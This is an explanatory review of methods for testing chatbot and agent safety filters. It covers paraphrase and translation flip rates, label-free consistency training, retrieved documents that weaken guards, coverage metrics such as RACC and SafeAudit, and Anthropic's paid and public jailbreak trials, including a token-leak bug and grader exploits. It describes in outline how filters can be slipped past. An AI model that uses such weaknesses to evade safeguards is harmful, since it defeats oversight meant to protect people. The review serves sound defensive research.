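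The experiment used paraphrases of the chatbot's replies, not of the users' requests, so the results apply to output filters. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, answered prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting hate speech. It then paraphrased its answers and discarded any paraphrases it judged to have changed the meaning. The filters scored each reply from 0 to 1, where 1 means certainly safe (the reverse of the scores described earlier).

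Some of the differences were large. One filter scored the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at only 0.41, which counts as unsafe. Pinneri and Louizos also wrote 15 to 18 paraphrases of a refusal by hand and placed them after many different prompts. The larger Llama Guard gave "Let's move on to another topic, shall we?" an average score of 0.96, close to the 0.999 for the original refusal. After at least one prompt, though, the two scores differed by 0.98, an almost complete reversal.

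For the automatic paraphrases they report set-level flip rates in three bands, according to how the filter scored the original reply:

| Filter | Confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Ambiguous (0.25 to 0.75) | Confidently safe (0.75 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
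| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |

The first column is the most worrying because, for four of the six filters, at least half of the replies that the filter classified as unsafe with high confidence had a paraphrase that it classified as safe. But the replies had no human labels, so some of these flips may have corrected false alarms, such as a polite refusal wrongly flagged as unsafe.

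Pinneri and Louizos do not say how many replies each band contained or how many paraphrases each reply had, but there were probably few unsafe replies, judging by the percentages. For the larger Llama Guard, they report a flip rate of 59.09 percent across all replies that scored below 0.5, which is exactly what 13 flips among 22 replies would give. With 22 replies, the true rate could be anywhere from about 39 to 77 percent. The safe bands must have been much bigger, because a flip rate of 0.06 percent is possible only with more than 1,500 replies.

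### Training a filter to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the filters to score all paraphrases of a reply alike, without using any human labels. The filter first scores every paraphrase in a set. A formula turns those scores into a single target for the whole set, and the training adjusts a small number of added weights to bring each score closer to the target. The quantity that the training minimizes is the average distance from the target:

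loss = (|*p*₁ − *t*| + |*p*₂ − *t*| + … + |*p*ₙ − *t*|) / *n*

Here *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the scores of the *n* paraphrases and *t* is the target.

The result depends on how the formula picks the target. The obvious choices are the mean and the median. Pinneri and Louizos propose a "skew-aware" target instead, which takes three steps:

1. Convert each score *p* to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which spreads out scores that are close to 0 or 1.
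2. Measure whether the scores have a long tail on one side. The measure is Bowley's skewness, (*Q*₃ + *Q*₁ − 2*Q*₂) / (*Q*₃ − *Q*₁), where *Q*₁, *Q*₂ and *Q*₃ are the quartiles.
3. If a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, use a low target, such as the 25th percentile. If a few score much lower, use a high one, such as the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetric, use a target slightly below the middle, such as the 40th percentile.

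For example, a filter might give five paraphrases of a request safety scores of 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95. Training toward their mean, 0.55, would train the filter to classify all five as safe. The skewness is about 0.7, which indicates a tail of high scores, so the skew-aware target is the 25th percentile, 0.30, and the filter learns to classify all five as unsafe.

This is a cautious choice when most of the scores are low, but an incautious one when most are high. If an unsafe reply has paraphrases that score 0.05, 0.10, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, the target is 0.70, and the training removes the two correct verdicts. Without labels, the method can only extend the filter's majority verdict to the whole set.

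The next table shows the results of skew-aware training. The first column of figures is the average of the three bands, which Pinneri and Louizos use as their main result. The next two columns split the replies at a score of 0.5, where the verdict changes. Accuracy is measured on BeaverTails, whose replies have human labels.

| Filter | Flip rate, average of bands | Flip rate, first judged unsafe | Flip rate, first judged safe | Accuracy |
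|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.3% → 2.9% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.3% → 3.6% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 79.7% → 65.3% | 1.5% → 2.3% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.8% → 3.6% | 48.0% → 49.1% |
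| ShieldGemma, 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.1% → 1.8% | 47.7% → 49.1% |

Across the six filters, the average of the bands fell by about 58 percent, and accuracy rose for five of them. Pinneri and Louizos also found gains on most filters with writing styles not included in training.

The results are less favorable when replies are split at 0.5. Flip rates fell by about a third on average for replies that the filter first judged unsafe, but rose on five of the six filters for replies that it first judged safe. These increases were small but applied to far more replies. If there were 22 unsafe replies and 1,600 safe ones, the larger Llama Guard would have flipped on about 22 replies before training, 13 unsafe and 9 safe. After training, it would have flipped on about 25 of the safe ones alone. The total number of flips may therefore have increased.

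The average of the bands is a poor measure because it gives a band with a dozen replies the same weight as one with 1,500. In a second experiment in the same paper, the researchers applied temperature scaling to the smaller ShieldGemma, and this average fell from 35 percent to 1 percent. Temperature scaling divides every log-odds value by a constant, which pulls scores toward 0.5, the threshold for a verdict, but never across it. As Pinneri and Louizos explain, every verdict stayed the same, and the replies had only moved from one band to another. The rates on either side of 0.5 did not change, so they are the ones to compare.

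### The same request with documents attached

A verdict can also change when the request keeps its wording but other text is added to the prompt. Many chatbots use retrieval, in which the application looks up documents related to a request and adds them to the prompt. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, tested whether harmless documents change a filter's verdict. They attached five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests. The filters were three versions of Llama Guard and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which they gave the same kind of instructions as Llama Guard.

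The documents changed 10.9 percent of the verdicts on average, and between 3 and 24 percent for individual filters. Each of these flips was either a correction, where a wrong verdict became right, or a degradation, where a right verdict became wrong. On average, 72 percent were degradations, and the miss rate rose by about 7 percentage points. For harmful requests, the change in the miss rate is the flip rate multiplied by the difference between the share of flips that are degradations and the share that are corrections. Llama Guard 4 had a flip rate of 24 percent, and about 90 percent of its flips were degradations, so its miss rate rose by about 19 percentage points (24 × (0.9 − 0.1)).

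When the filters judged replies instead, the documents changed 8.4 percent of verdicts. The replies had no labels, so the researchers checked 150 flips by hand, 30 per filter, and found that 64 percent were degradations. The share ranged from 33 percent for Llama Guard 3 to 80 percent for Llama Guard 4, but 30 flips per filter are too few for a precise comparison. Llama Guard 4, the least stable filter on requests, was the most stable of the three Llama Guards on replies.

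She and colleagues repeated the test with 1,569 safe requests that superficially resemble harmful ones. The flip rate was about 14 percent, slightly higher than for harmful requests, but only a third of these flips were degradations, and most of the flips removed false alarms. As the researchers also suggest, encyclopedia text may make a whole prompt look safer, so the filter misses more harmful requests and wrongly flags fewer safe ones. Someone who saw only the two flip rates would wrongly conclude that the documents did similar damage in both cases.

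One attempted repair, telling the filters to ignore any retrieved documents, had a similar problem. It lowered the flip rate on requests for three of the five filters, but for four of the five it raised the share of flips that were degradations.

### Flips that have nothing to do with wording

Some filters change their verdicts even when nothing important in the input has changed. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) measured this in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*. They tested 19 guards that check whether an AI agent's next action is safe, given the user's request and what the agent has done so far. They reworded or translated only the request and left the action and its label unchanged. As a placebo, they changed only the spacing.

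The placebo alone changed 12.7 percent of gpt-oss-120b's verdicts, and six kinds of English rewording changed between 12.4 and 14.9 percent. Without the placebo, a tester would have blamed wording for flips that were almost entirely noise. Demirkiran and Ernstberger therefore subtract each guard's placebo rate from its flip rate. After this adjustment, English rewording changed at most 1.4 percent of the verdicts of any general-purpose model. Two guards built for agents were more sensitive, at 1.8 and 3.5 percent. She et al. ran no such control, so some of the flips they report may also be noise, particularly for the gpt-oss models.

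These results look much better than those of Pinneri and Louizos, but the two studies are hard to compare. Demirkiran and Ernstberger report per-item rates, which are lower than set-level rates for the same filter. Their guards also judge an action that stays the same, with the request only as background, which is easier than judging the reworded text itself.

Translation had a larger effect than rewording, and some requests were again affected far more than the average. Translating the requests into Turkish changed 9.3 percent of the verdicts of TS-Guard, one of the specialized guards. For one request, about finding a hotel in Paris, the share of actions that TS-Guard blocked rose from 12 to 92 percent.

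### A filter that never flips

An objection to this definition of coverage is that a filter has a flip rate of zero if it calls every text safe or every text unsafe. A developer who tries only to reduce flips could move a filter toward either extreme without noticing.

Pinneri and Louizos saw this happen when they used the mean as the training target. For the smaller filters, the mean left a flip rate of only 3.2 percent in the ambiguous band, compared with 31.7 percent for the skew-aware target. For the larger filters, the figures were 13.8 and 28.7 percent. But training toward the mean pushed scores upward, and some filters no longer rated any reply as confidently unsafe. They call such a filter "robust in a trivial sense". Accuracy fell by a relative 0.7 percent for the larger filters and 1.3 percent for the smaller ones. The median also lowered accuracy, while the skew-aware target raised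 it by more than 2 percent. The losses were less than one percentage point, but a developer who chose the target by flip rate alone would have picked the mean.

Even the better training method does not make a filter accurate. The smaller ShieldGemma had the largest proportional drop in its average flip rate, but after training it still gave the wrong verdict on 51 percent of the BeaverTails replies.

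A filter can also be consistent because it ignores the text that the tester changes. In the agent study, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts under every rewording and translation. Demirkiran and Ernstberger then removed the user's request from its prompt, and its verdict still matched the one it gave with the original wording in all 3,660 comparisons. It was also the most accurate guard in the study, because the agent's earlier steps contained all the information it needed. Its consistency therefore does not show how well it understands a reworded request.

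People who favor consistency tests can reply that testers are free to report the flip rate alongside the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. A filter that calls everything safe is then easy to spot, because its miss rate is 100 percent. The error rates also show whether a change in verdicts did any harm. ShieldAgent, another of the specialized guards, changed 12.1 percent of its verdicts when the requests were in Swahili, the highest rate for any guard under translation. But its false-alarm rate fell by 5.3 percentage points, and it caught nearly as many unsafe actions as before.

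This reply is convincing, but accepting it means losing part of the original advantage, because measuring error rates requires labels. It still requires fewer labels than an ordinary test set of the same size. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning of a request also keeps its label, so 100 labeled requests with 15 paraphrases each provide 1,600 texts on which to measure errors.

The tester can also add cases in which the verdict should change. In the bank scam example, the filter should keep its verdict when the scammer rewords the request, but change it for the bank employee's request. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026), which covers harm that arises from images and text together, uses pairs of harmful and harmless samples that differ only by minimal edits. It reports how often the two verdicts differ and how often both are correct. A perfect classifier scores 100 percent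 on both measures, and a filter that calls everything safe scores zero on both. The gap between the two scores is the share of pairs in which the classifier calls the harmful sample safe and the harmless one unsafe.

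## Coverage measured by searching for untested cases

People who favor searching argue that rewording tests and grids miss the worst gaps because they start from an existing text or list. The same people often plan a filter's tests and its training data, as HaloGuard's developers did with a single grid. If the planners never thought of a kind of request, it is missing from both, so the filter is likely to be weak where nobody tests it. Someone trying to get past the filter has no reason to use only the kinds of requests the planners thought of. On this view, a tester should judge coverage by what a serious search still finds.

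Anthropic's experience supports the argument, because testers found two faults that have no cell in a grid of framings, depths and formats. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a report from a paid tester that seemed to defeat the company's first system completely. The cause was a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) of a reply after the output filter had flagged it. Testing also exposed the gap between separate input and output filters, which led Anthropic to combine them.

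A search can target either cases missing from a test set or requests that get past the filter. Researchers designed the next three measures, all of test sets, for related problems, so a developer has to work out how much of each applies to filters.

### Texts with no test nearby

Broestl, Struever and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Framework for Quantifying Semantic Test Coverage in RAG Systems*, wanted to help developers of chatbots that answer questions from a company's documents. Such a developer has a list of test questions and needs to know which parts of the documents none of them touches. The method has five steps:

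1. Split the documents into passages of about 500 tokens. An embedding model then turns each passage and each question into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
2. Discard any question that lies far from the others, on the assumption that it is off topic.
3. For each passage, find the distance *d* to the nearest remaining question. The distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is 0 when they point the same way.
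4. Average these distances over all *n* passages and subtract the result from one: coverage = 1 − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) / *n*.
5. Sort the passages into clusters with similar vectors and look for clusters that are far from any question. A language model names their themes and suggests new questions.

The framework also includes a "weighted" score, which averages the distances within each cluster and then weights those averages by cluster size. As defined, it always equals the basic score, because weighting group averages by group size gives the overall average.

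For one product with 415 passages and 31 test questions, coverage was 69.4 percent, and four of the five clusters had gaps. Adding questions on the missing themes raised coverage to 77.6 percent. This improvement is nearly circular, because questions written about a passage usually lie near it. The higher score also does not show that the new questions would expose more wrong answers.

The percentages are also easy to misread, because a topic that nobody has tested can score well above zero. In a second experiment, Broestl and colleagues mixed a document about birds into an investment fund's prospectus and used five questions, all about the fund. The bird cluster still scored 43.2 percent. They say the score is useful only for comparing one test set with another.

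No set of documents contains every request a filter will receive. The nearest substitute is probably a sample of real traffic, which a developer could search for clusters far from every test case. This could expose a missing topic, such as fentanyl, which was nearly absent from the older safety dataset that Ugarte and colleagues examined. It would not find a wording that no user has tried yet, and it might miss an untested language because some embedding models place a translation close to the original.

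The second step would weaken a filter test, because unusual wordings are often the most valuable test cases. Similar meaning is also a poor guide to the label. The scammer's request and the bank employee's are likely to have similar vectors, so a test of one would seem to cover the other. Broestl and colleagues acknowledge that embeddings can handle negation and context badly.

### Directions inside a model

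Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, measure a test set by its effect on the model under test. As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a vector of internal activations. The researchers recorded these vectors for 100 harmful prompts, spread evenly over the categories of harm, and applied principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They kept 64 directions. A test prompt *x* then gets a score on each direction *j*:

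*f*ⱼ(*x*) = *v*ⱼ · (*h*(*x*) − *μ*)

Here *h*(*x*) is the model's activation vector for the prompt, *μ* is the average vector for the 100 calibration prompts, and *v*ⱼ is the direction. A high score means the prompt's activation vector lies far along that direction.

Six criteria turn these scores into coverage figures. The simplest is the share of the 64 directions on which at least one test prompt scores above a threshold. The second counts the directions that rank among the top two for at least one prompt, and the third counts how many of ten levels of strength the prompts reach on each direction. The other three concern combinations. One counts how many of the 2,016 possible pairs of directions at least one prompt activates together, which resembles pairwise testing except that the axes come from the model instead of a designer. The last two group the calibration prompts into 32 clusters.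 One counts the clusters that the test prompts reach, and the other counts the clusters that have a test prompt far from the center.

To check the criteria, the researchers took a random set of harmful prompts and added one type of prompt at a time. They wanted coverage to rise most for successful jailbreaks and hardly at all for paraphrases or harmless prompts. This table shows the average change for three chat models on prompts from SORRY-Bench. The last column averages five older measures based on the activity of individual neurons.

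| Prompts added | RACC, average of six criteria | Neuron measures |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | +5.8% | +8.8% |
| Paraphrases of prompts in the set | +1.7% | +7.8% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +9.6% |

RACC ranked the four types in the intended order, while the neuron measures ranked harmless prompts highest. The researchers also used both to select half of a pool in which half of the prompts were paraphrases or harmless. Useful prompts made up 70 percent of RACC's selection and 25 percent of the neuron measures' selection, which is worse than choosing at random.

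RACC's goal of treating paraphrases as redundant is mistaken for filters, because Pinneri and Louizos found that paraphrasing a reply can reverse a filter's verdict. A test set with a single wording of each request could score well on RACC and miss every such failure. By design, harmless prompts also don't raise a test set's RACC score, so the score doesn't measure how well the set detects false alarms.

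The directions seem to follow topic more than harm. All 100 calibration prompts are harmful, so the analysis finds how harmful prompts differ from one another, not necessarily how they differ from safe ones. In one case study, the prompt that added the most pairs of directions was a question about how to protect users' data from hackers, which is harmless under almost any policy.

The designer's choice of the 100 prompts also has a large influence on the result. The combined score was 25 percent lower on average when the test prompts came from different categories of harm than the calibration prompts. Wei and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the directions carry real meaning. But it also means that testing a harm raises the RACC score less if the calibration set lacks that harm.

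Many filters are language models, so their developers could apply RACC to them. However, the experiments covered only chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and outside testers usually can't see a commercial filter's internal activations, which RACC requires.

### New cases that old rules do not stop

*Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes SafeAudit, a method for finding what a safety benchmark leaves out. The method concerns agents, language models that act through tools such as email or payment services. The harm comes from what the agent does, and the user often has no bad intent. In one case, a user asks an agent to reply to an invoice and use the payment link in the same email. The agent replies to the right invoice but uses a possibly malicious link from another thread.

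SafeAudit first turns the benchmark into rules. For each test case, a language model writes a short rule specific enough to prevent the failure in that case. An algorithm picks a small set of rules that together cover the cases, and a person removes duplicates. With these rules in its instructions, the agent should pass the whole benchmark.

A language model then generates new cases. It lists sequences of tool calls that a real user might need, works out where each could go wrong, and writes 20 concrete cases for each of 25 patterns, 500 in all. The researchers add the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time and remove every new case that becomes safe. What remains gives the result:

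uncovered rate = cases still unsafe under all the rules / cases generated

A failure counts as already represented in a benchmark if a rule drawn from the benchmark would prevent it. This criterion removes the need to decide whether two cases look alike, which is the weak point of clustering.

Across three benchmarks and 12 environments, such as email or travel booking, Chen and colleagues report that more than 20 percent of unsafe behavior was uncovered. The rates in individual environments varied widely:

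| Benchmark and environment | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench, email | 56.4% | 52.2% | 27.8% |
| AgentHarm, finance | 12.8% | 8.0% | 16.8% |
| ToolSafety, web search | 41.6% | 5.6% | 10.2% |
| ToolSafety, utilities | 78.0% | 30.2% | 34.6% |

The average over all 36 combinations of environment and model is about 31 percent, but 17 of them are below 20 percent, including every result for AgentHarm. These percentages are shares of the cases that SafeAudit generated, so the headline figure does not mean that the benchmarks miss a fifth of all possible failures.

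The uncovered rate also depends on the agent being tested. In five Agent-SafetyBench environments, it ranged from 6.6 to 13.4 percent for GPT-5 and from 27.8 to 46.4 percent for Qwen3-32B. The benchmark was the same, so the difference must come largely from the agents. The rate changes if an agent disobeys a rule that does apply, or if it was unlikely to fail in the first place.

Chen and colleagues also compared the leftover cases with the benchmarks by cause of failure, point of failure and scenario. In most environments, more than half of these cases followed a pattern missing from the benchmark. The rest matched failures that were already in the benchmark but that the rules had not prevented. The lowest rates may be partly noise, because the model that judged safety was right only 91.5 percent of the time.

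A developer could run a similar test on a filter that reads a written policy by turning the existing test set into policy rules, generating new harmful requests and counting the ones the filter still passes. The same ambiguity would remain, since a miss could come from a gap in the test set or from a filter that applies its policy badly. Someone would have to read the missed requests to tell which.

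### Thousands of hours of human testing

Open-ended testing by people needs no embedding model or rule set. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented case, although the developers began by writing a policy, which they call a constitution, that lists forbidden and permitted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, for example, it forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals but permits explanations of high-school chemistry.

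A language model without safety training wrote requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless replies. Another model removed accidental refusals. The developers then translated and paraphrased the texts, and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks. They also used a model to generate new attacks, and added ordinary harmless texts to limit false alarms. The training data therefore came largely from planned variations, much like HaloGuard's.

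For the test, Anthropic invited 405 people from 800 applicants and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would make the guarded model answer all ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from an unguarded model. About 183 people actively took part over two months, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90 percent interval, 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six.

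The filters that achieved this result also refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, which few services could accept. Their near-perfect record is weak evidence of how the same method would perform with a tolerable false-alarm rate. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons alone, which raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7 percent. Under the first test's broader policy, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the improved method had a false-alarm rate of about 1.74 percent.

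In tests by Sharma and colleagues, the practical version blocked more than 95 percent of automatically generated attacks, compared with 14 percent for the model alone. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to break a system guarded against chemical-weapons requests. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. For the first five days, nobody got the system to answer all eight questions. Four people did in the last two days, and one of them used an approach that Anthropic judged universal. If the trial had ended after five days, it would have looked as successful as the first trial.

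Anthropic argues that the trial was easier than real misuse. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, and the company left the filters unchanged all week, though in normal service it could have patched them. Both points are reasonable, but participants in the first test also received feedback, and paid testers may exploit weaknesses in the grader. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports in the first test mostly did this instead of defeating the filters.

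The successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, dates from January 2026. Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems and counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", approaches that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions:

| System | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
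| Combined filter | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with internal probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The refusal rate in the first row is lower than the 0.38 percent reported in 2025 because the researchers rebuilt the older design and gave it a new threshold.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The one vulnerability they found took 30 hours to find, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak when the paper appeared. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1 percent to the computation required. The reduction in computation is clear, but the evidence for better protection is weak. At the two-stage filter's rate, testers would find between one and two vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, so finding one does not show that the final system is any safer. The final system also refused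 slightly more real traffic than the two systems before it.

### A search without a denominator

A search doesn't show how many weaknesses remain. With a grid, a tester can at least report that the filter passed in 26 of 27 cells. The number of weaknesses found per thousand queries measures effort, and a tester can lower it without exploring anything new by sending hundreds of small variations of an idea that has already failed to get past the filter.

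Defenders of searching can reply that a grid has a known total only because its designers decided where to stop adding cases. Effort also matters to someone deciding whether an attack is worthwhile. Testers needed an average of 27 hours to find each of four universal jailbreaks against the older pair of filters, and 100 hours to find the only one against the combined filter. These times are useful for comparing systems if the testers and rewards are similar, but they don't measure what share of harmful requests gets through.

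The results of a search also depend on who carries it out. Participants in the paid program sent 569,000 queries to the two-stage filter without finding a universal jailbreak, but experts outside the program found several, with automated tools and considerable effort. Results also depend on which questions the searchers target. In the 2025 test, more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest.

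The results of automated searches also depend on the search method. With GPT-4o-mini as the email agent, SafeAudit found an uncovered rate of 56.4 percent, while asking a language model for unsafe cases gave 31.8 percent against the same benchmark. SafeAudit's rate leveled off as the number of cases grew toward 100, but this may only mean that one generator had stopped producing new kinds of cases. Chen and colleagues do not claim that their search is complete. The best way to handle this problem is to publish the testers' skills, hours, tools and rewards with the result, and to treat the number of failures found as a minimum. A search that finds no failures is stronger evidence of coverage when it includes more attempts and more varied ones.

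Measures based on a model's internals also vary because they depend on the model being tested. On SORRY-Bench, the starting set of prompts in the RACC experiments covered 53 percent of the directions in Vicuna, 49 percent in Llama 2 and 99 percent in Qwen 2.5. The threshold matters as much as the model. In a separate run on Vicuna, raising the threshold from 3 to 8 reduced coverage from 72 to 20 percent. The researchers offer a version that sets its thresholds from the calibration prompts, and the ranking of test sets mostly stayed the same when they changed the settings. A developer can therefore use RACC to choose between two test sets for one model, but readers need to know the model and the threshold to interpret a figure such as 53 percent.

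Despite these objections, if a tester gets a harmful request past the filter, the gap is real, however skilled or lucky the tester was. The harder problem is that no company can easily buy another 1,700 hours of expert testing every time it upgrades a filter. But a developer who works out why a request got through can add that kind of wording to the grid, as HaloGuard's developers did with language, and rerun those cases on each new version at little cost.

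## Whether a reworded request still deserves the same verdict

Before a developer can add a new wording to the grid, someone has to decide its label. Testers usually just copy the label of the original request to every reformulation. This works only if a harmful request stays harmful at any depth and in any framing or format. If a reformulation is harmless, the filter may correctly pass it, but the tester will count a miss.

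### Depth can change the label

Most policies would allow a request for an overview of the bank scam, which could be a consumer-protection leaflet, but forbid a request for a message ready to send to the bank's customers, because it could be used to commit the crime. Format usually makes no difference, since a working scam message is as harmful in a list as in prose. An exception would be a format that turns general information into a usable product, such as a text message from the bank, but none of HaloGuard's three formats does this.

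Framing is harder to judge. If a character in a story dictates a working scam message, the reader still gets that message, so the label stays the same. But framing can also change what the person is asking for. Ugarte and colleagues had a language model write unsafe prompts about child abuse that appeal to authority. One of these prompts cites child psychologists and UNICEF, then asks how to discipline a child without physical or emotional abuse. The appeal to authority was supposed to change only the style, but the result is a question a careful parent might ask. Another of their "unsafe" examples asks why failures in Maine's child-abuse investigations persist, and a third asks in slang about election polling.

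These prompts had little effect on the original experiment, which judged the chat models' answers. They would have more effect on a test of filters, where a tester who trusted the "unsafe" label would count every correct pass as a miss. In the bank-scam grid, nine of the 27 cells ask for an overview, which makes 180 of the 540 texts. If half of those 180 were really consumer education, a perfect filter would pass 90 texts labeled harmful, giving it a miss rate of 17 percent.

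*HaloGuard 1.0* treats depth in two ways that are hard to reconcile. The developers call the grid's axes "orthogonal" to the meaning of a subcategory, which implies that changing the depth does not change the label. But they also write, in describing their safe training texts, that a domain is safe or unsafe "depending on intent, specificity, and operationality". Specificity is roughly what the depth axis varies, and operationality is whether someone could act on the answer.

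Their violence policy has the same problem. It labels requests about using accelerants in arson as harmful at all three depths, including the overview, yet it also lists "fire science education" as a legitimate use that a filter might misclassify as arson. The two are compatible if the harmful aim is clear in every overview request labeled harmful, for example because it asks how arsonists avoid detection. The developers check generated texts against their labels, but they don't report how often the overviews fail this check.

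They also sometimes limit safe subcategories near a sensitive topic to overviews. A filter trained this way could learn to treat a request for steps as a sign of harm, much as HaloGuard once did with non-Latin script. It might then flag a bank employee's request for a step-by-step procedure for helping a customer who has just been scammed.

### Labeling the request or the answer

One way to address the problem of depth is to judge the answer instead of the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI did this when training its chat models. The training penalizes unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and rewards helpful ones, including partial answers that leave out anything a person could act on. A model trained this way could answer the bank-scam request with the leaflet.

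It is less clear whether high-level answers are always safe. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) examines requests that have both legitimate and harmful uses, and sorts the responses into refusals, high-level answers, concrete answers to a safer version of the request, and direct answers. Direct answers were often unsafe. It also examines whether high-level answers can reveal something usable for harm, and whether a paraphrase can move a model from a safe response to an unsafe one.

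A request and the exchange it leads to can need different labels. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) includes an audit of 1,050 prompts with their responses. The prompt's label matched two human annotators' verdicts on the whole exchange only 61 and 57 percent of the time, and the verdict of Google's Gemini 63 percent of the time. After correction for chance, agreement was below 0.3 in every case, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Many of the mismatches depend on which model answers. For 159 prompts, exactly one of the tested models gave a harmful response. A tester who copies the request's label onto the reply will therefore often score an output filter against the wrong label.

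### Harmless twins

A tester can also deliberately make small changes that reverse the correct label. HaloGuard's developers write a harmless twin for every harmful subcategory, keeping the topic and as much of the vocabulary as possible but replacing the harmful intent with a legitimate one. A filter that reacts mainly to words such as "bank", "impersonate" and "account details" will give both texts the same verdict and get one of them wrong.

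The developers use nine legitimate angles. The requests in this table are illustrations for the bank scam, not examples from their data.

| Angle | A safe request about bank impersonation |
|---|---|
| Legal or statutory | Which laws cover impersonating a bank? |
| Historical | How did these scams change when customers moved online? |
| Scientific | Why do people believe messages like this? |
| Statistical | How much do victims lose in a typical year? |
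| Journalistic | What have newspapers reported about a recent case? |
| Policy | Should banks have to refund victims? |
| Clinical or forensic | How do investigators trace the sender? |
| Detection or enforcement | Which signs give a fake bank message away? |
| Etymological | Where does the word "phishing" come from? |

Each twin starts from a plan that names four to six real laws, cases, agencies, datasets or incidents and ends with an instruction to give no operational detail. The developers searched for these references to check them and corrected errors in about 3 percent. The dataset build fails if a harmful subcategory has no twin. The pairing is less complete for individual texts. The source pool has 155,769 twins, so one-to-one pairs would need 311,538 texts, but only 231,231 texts are linked to a partner.

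According to the developers, a filter can tell the two texts apart only by their intent. This is doubtful because the ban on operational detail makes the texts differ in depth as well as intent. A filter could sort most pairs correctly by checking whether the text requests something usable, or perhaps whether it mentions a law, without recognizing intent.

A reworded request is harder to judge when it asks for the same level of detail as the original. Suppose a bank's fraud team asks for a realistic fake message to use in a staff exercise. The purpose is legitimate, but the answer would work just as well for a scammer, who could also claim to work for the bank. HaloGuard's developers include claimed authorization among their attack-style wrappers, so they evidently don't want the filter to accept such a claim at face value. Here the policy has to specify whether the label depends on the stated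 purpose or on what the answer could be used for, because labelers can't decide that from the text alone.

The developers put the same wrappers, such as role-play or a code block, on both members of a pair so that the wrapper carries no information about the label and the filter has to rely on the request inside. They translate both harmful and safe texts for the same reason.

Keeping the original verdict works well for changes in encoding and layout, which don't affect what a person wants. It is less straightforward for an educational pretext, which is false when added to a scam request but may be true when added to the harmless version of that request. The developers deal with part of the problem by rejecting supposedly safe texts in which a perpetrator's request appears as fiction, history or a past event. The label then depends on the request and not the story around it, although a historian's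 question about how a particular fraud worked will still be a borderline case.

The idea behind twins is older than chatbot filters. In 2020 Divyansh Kaushik, Eduard Hovy and Zachary Lipton studied texts revised to reverse the correct label while keeping most of the wording, such as a favorable review made unfavorable. Classifiers trained on either the originals or the revisions failed on the other set. That same year Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, which make small edits to test items that change the correct answer, to show where a classifier's decision boundary lies.

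HaloGuard's twins are freshly written texts instead of small edits. This makes them more like real requests, which is useful for training, but worse for diagnosis. If an edit changes four words and the verdict doesn't change, the tester knows which four words the filter ignored. Two separately written texts can differ in length, tone and detail as well as intent. The developers haven't published results for a filter trained without twins, so it is hard to say how much of HaloGuard's performance comes from them.

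### Checking paraphrases and translations

People can check a few hundred reworded texts by hand, but for larger test sets they usually rely on a language model to confirm that the meaning hasn't changed. Pinneri and Louizos had a small model judge its own paraphrases. They report that, among very similar sentences, over 90 percent of the pairs it accepted as equivalent were equivalent.

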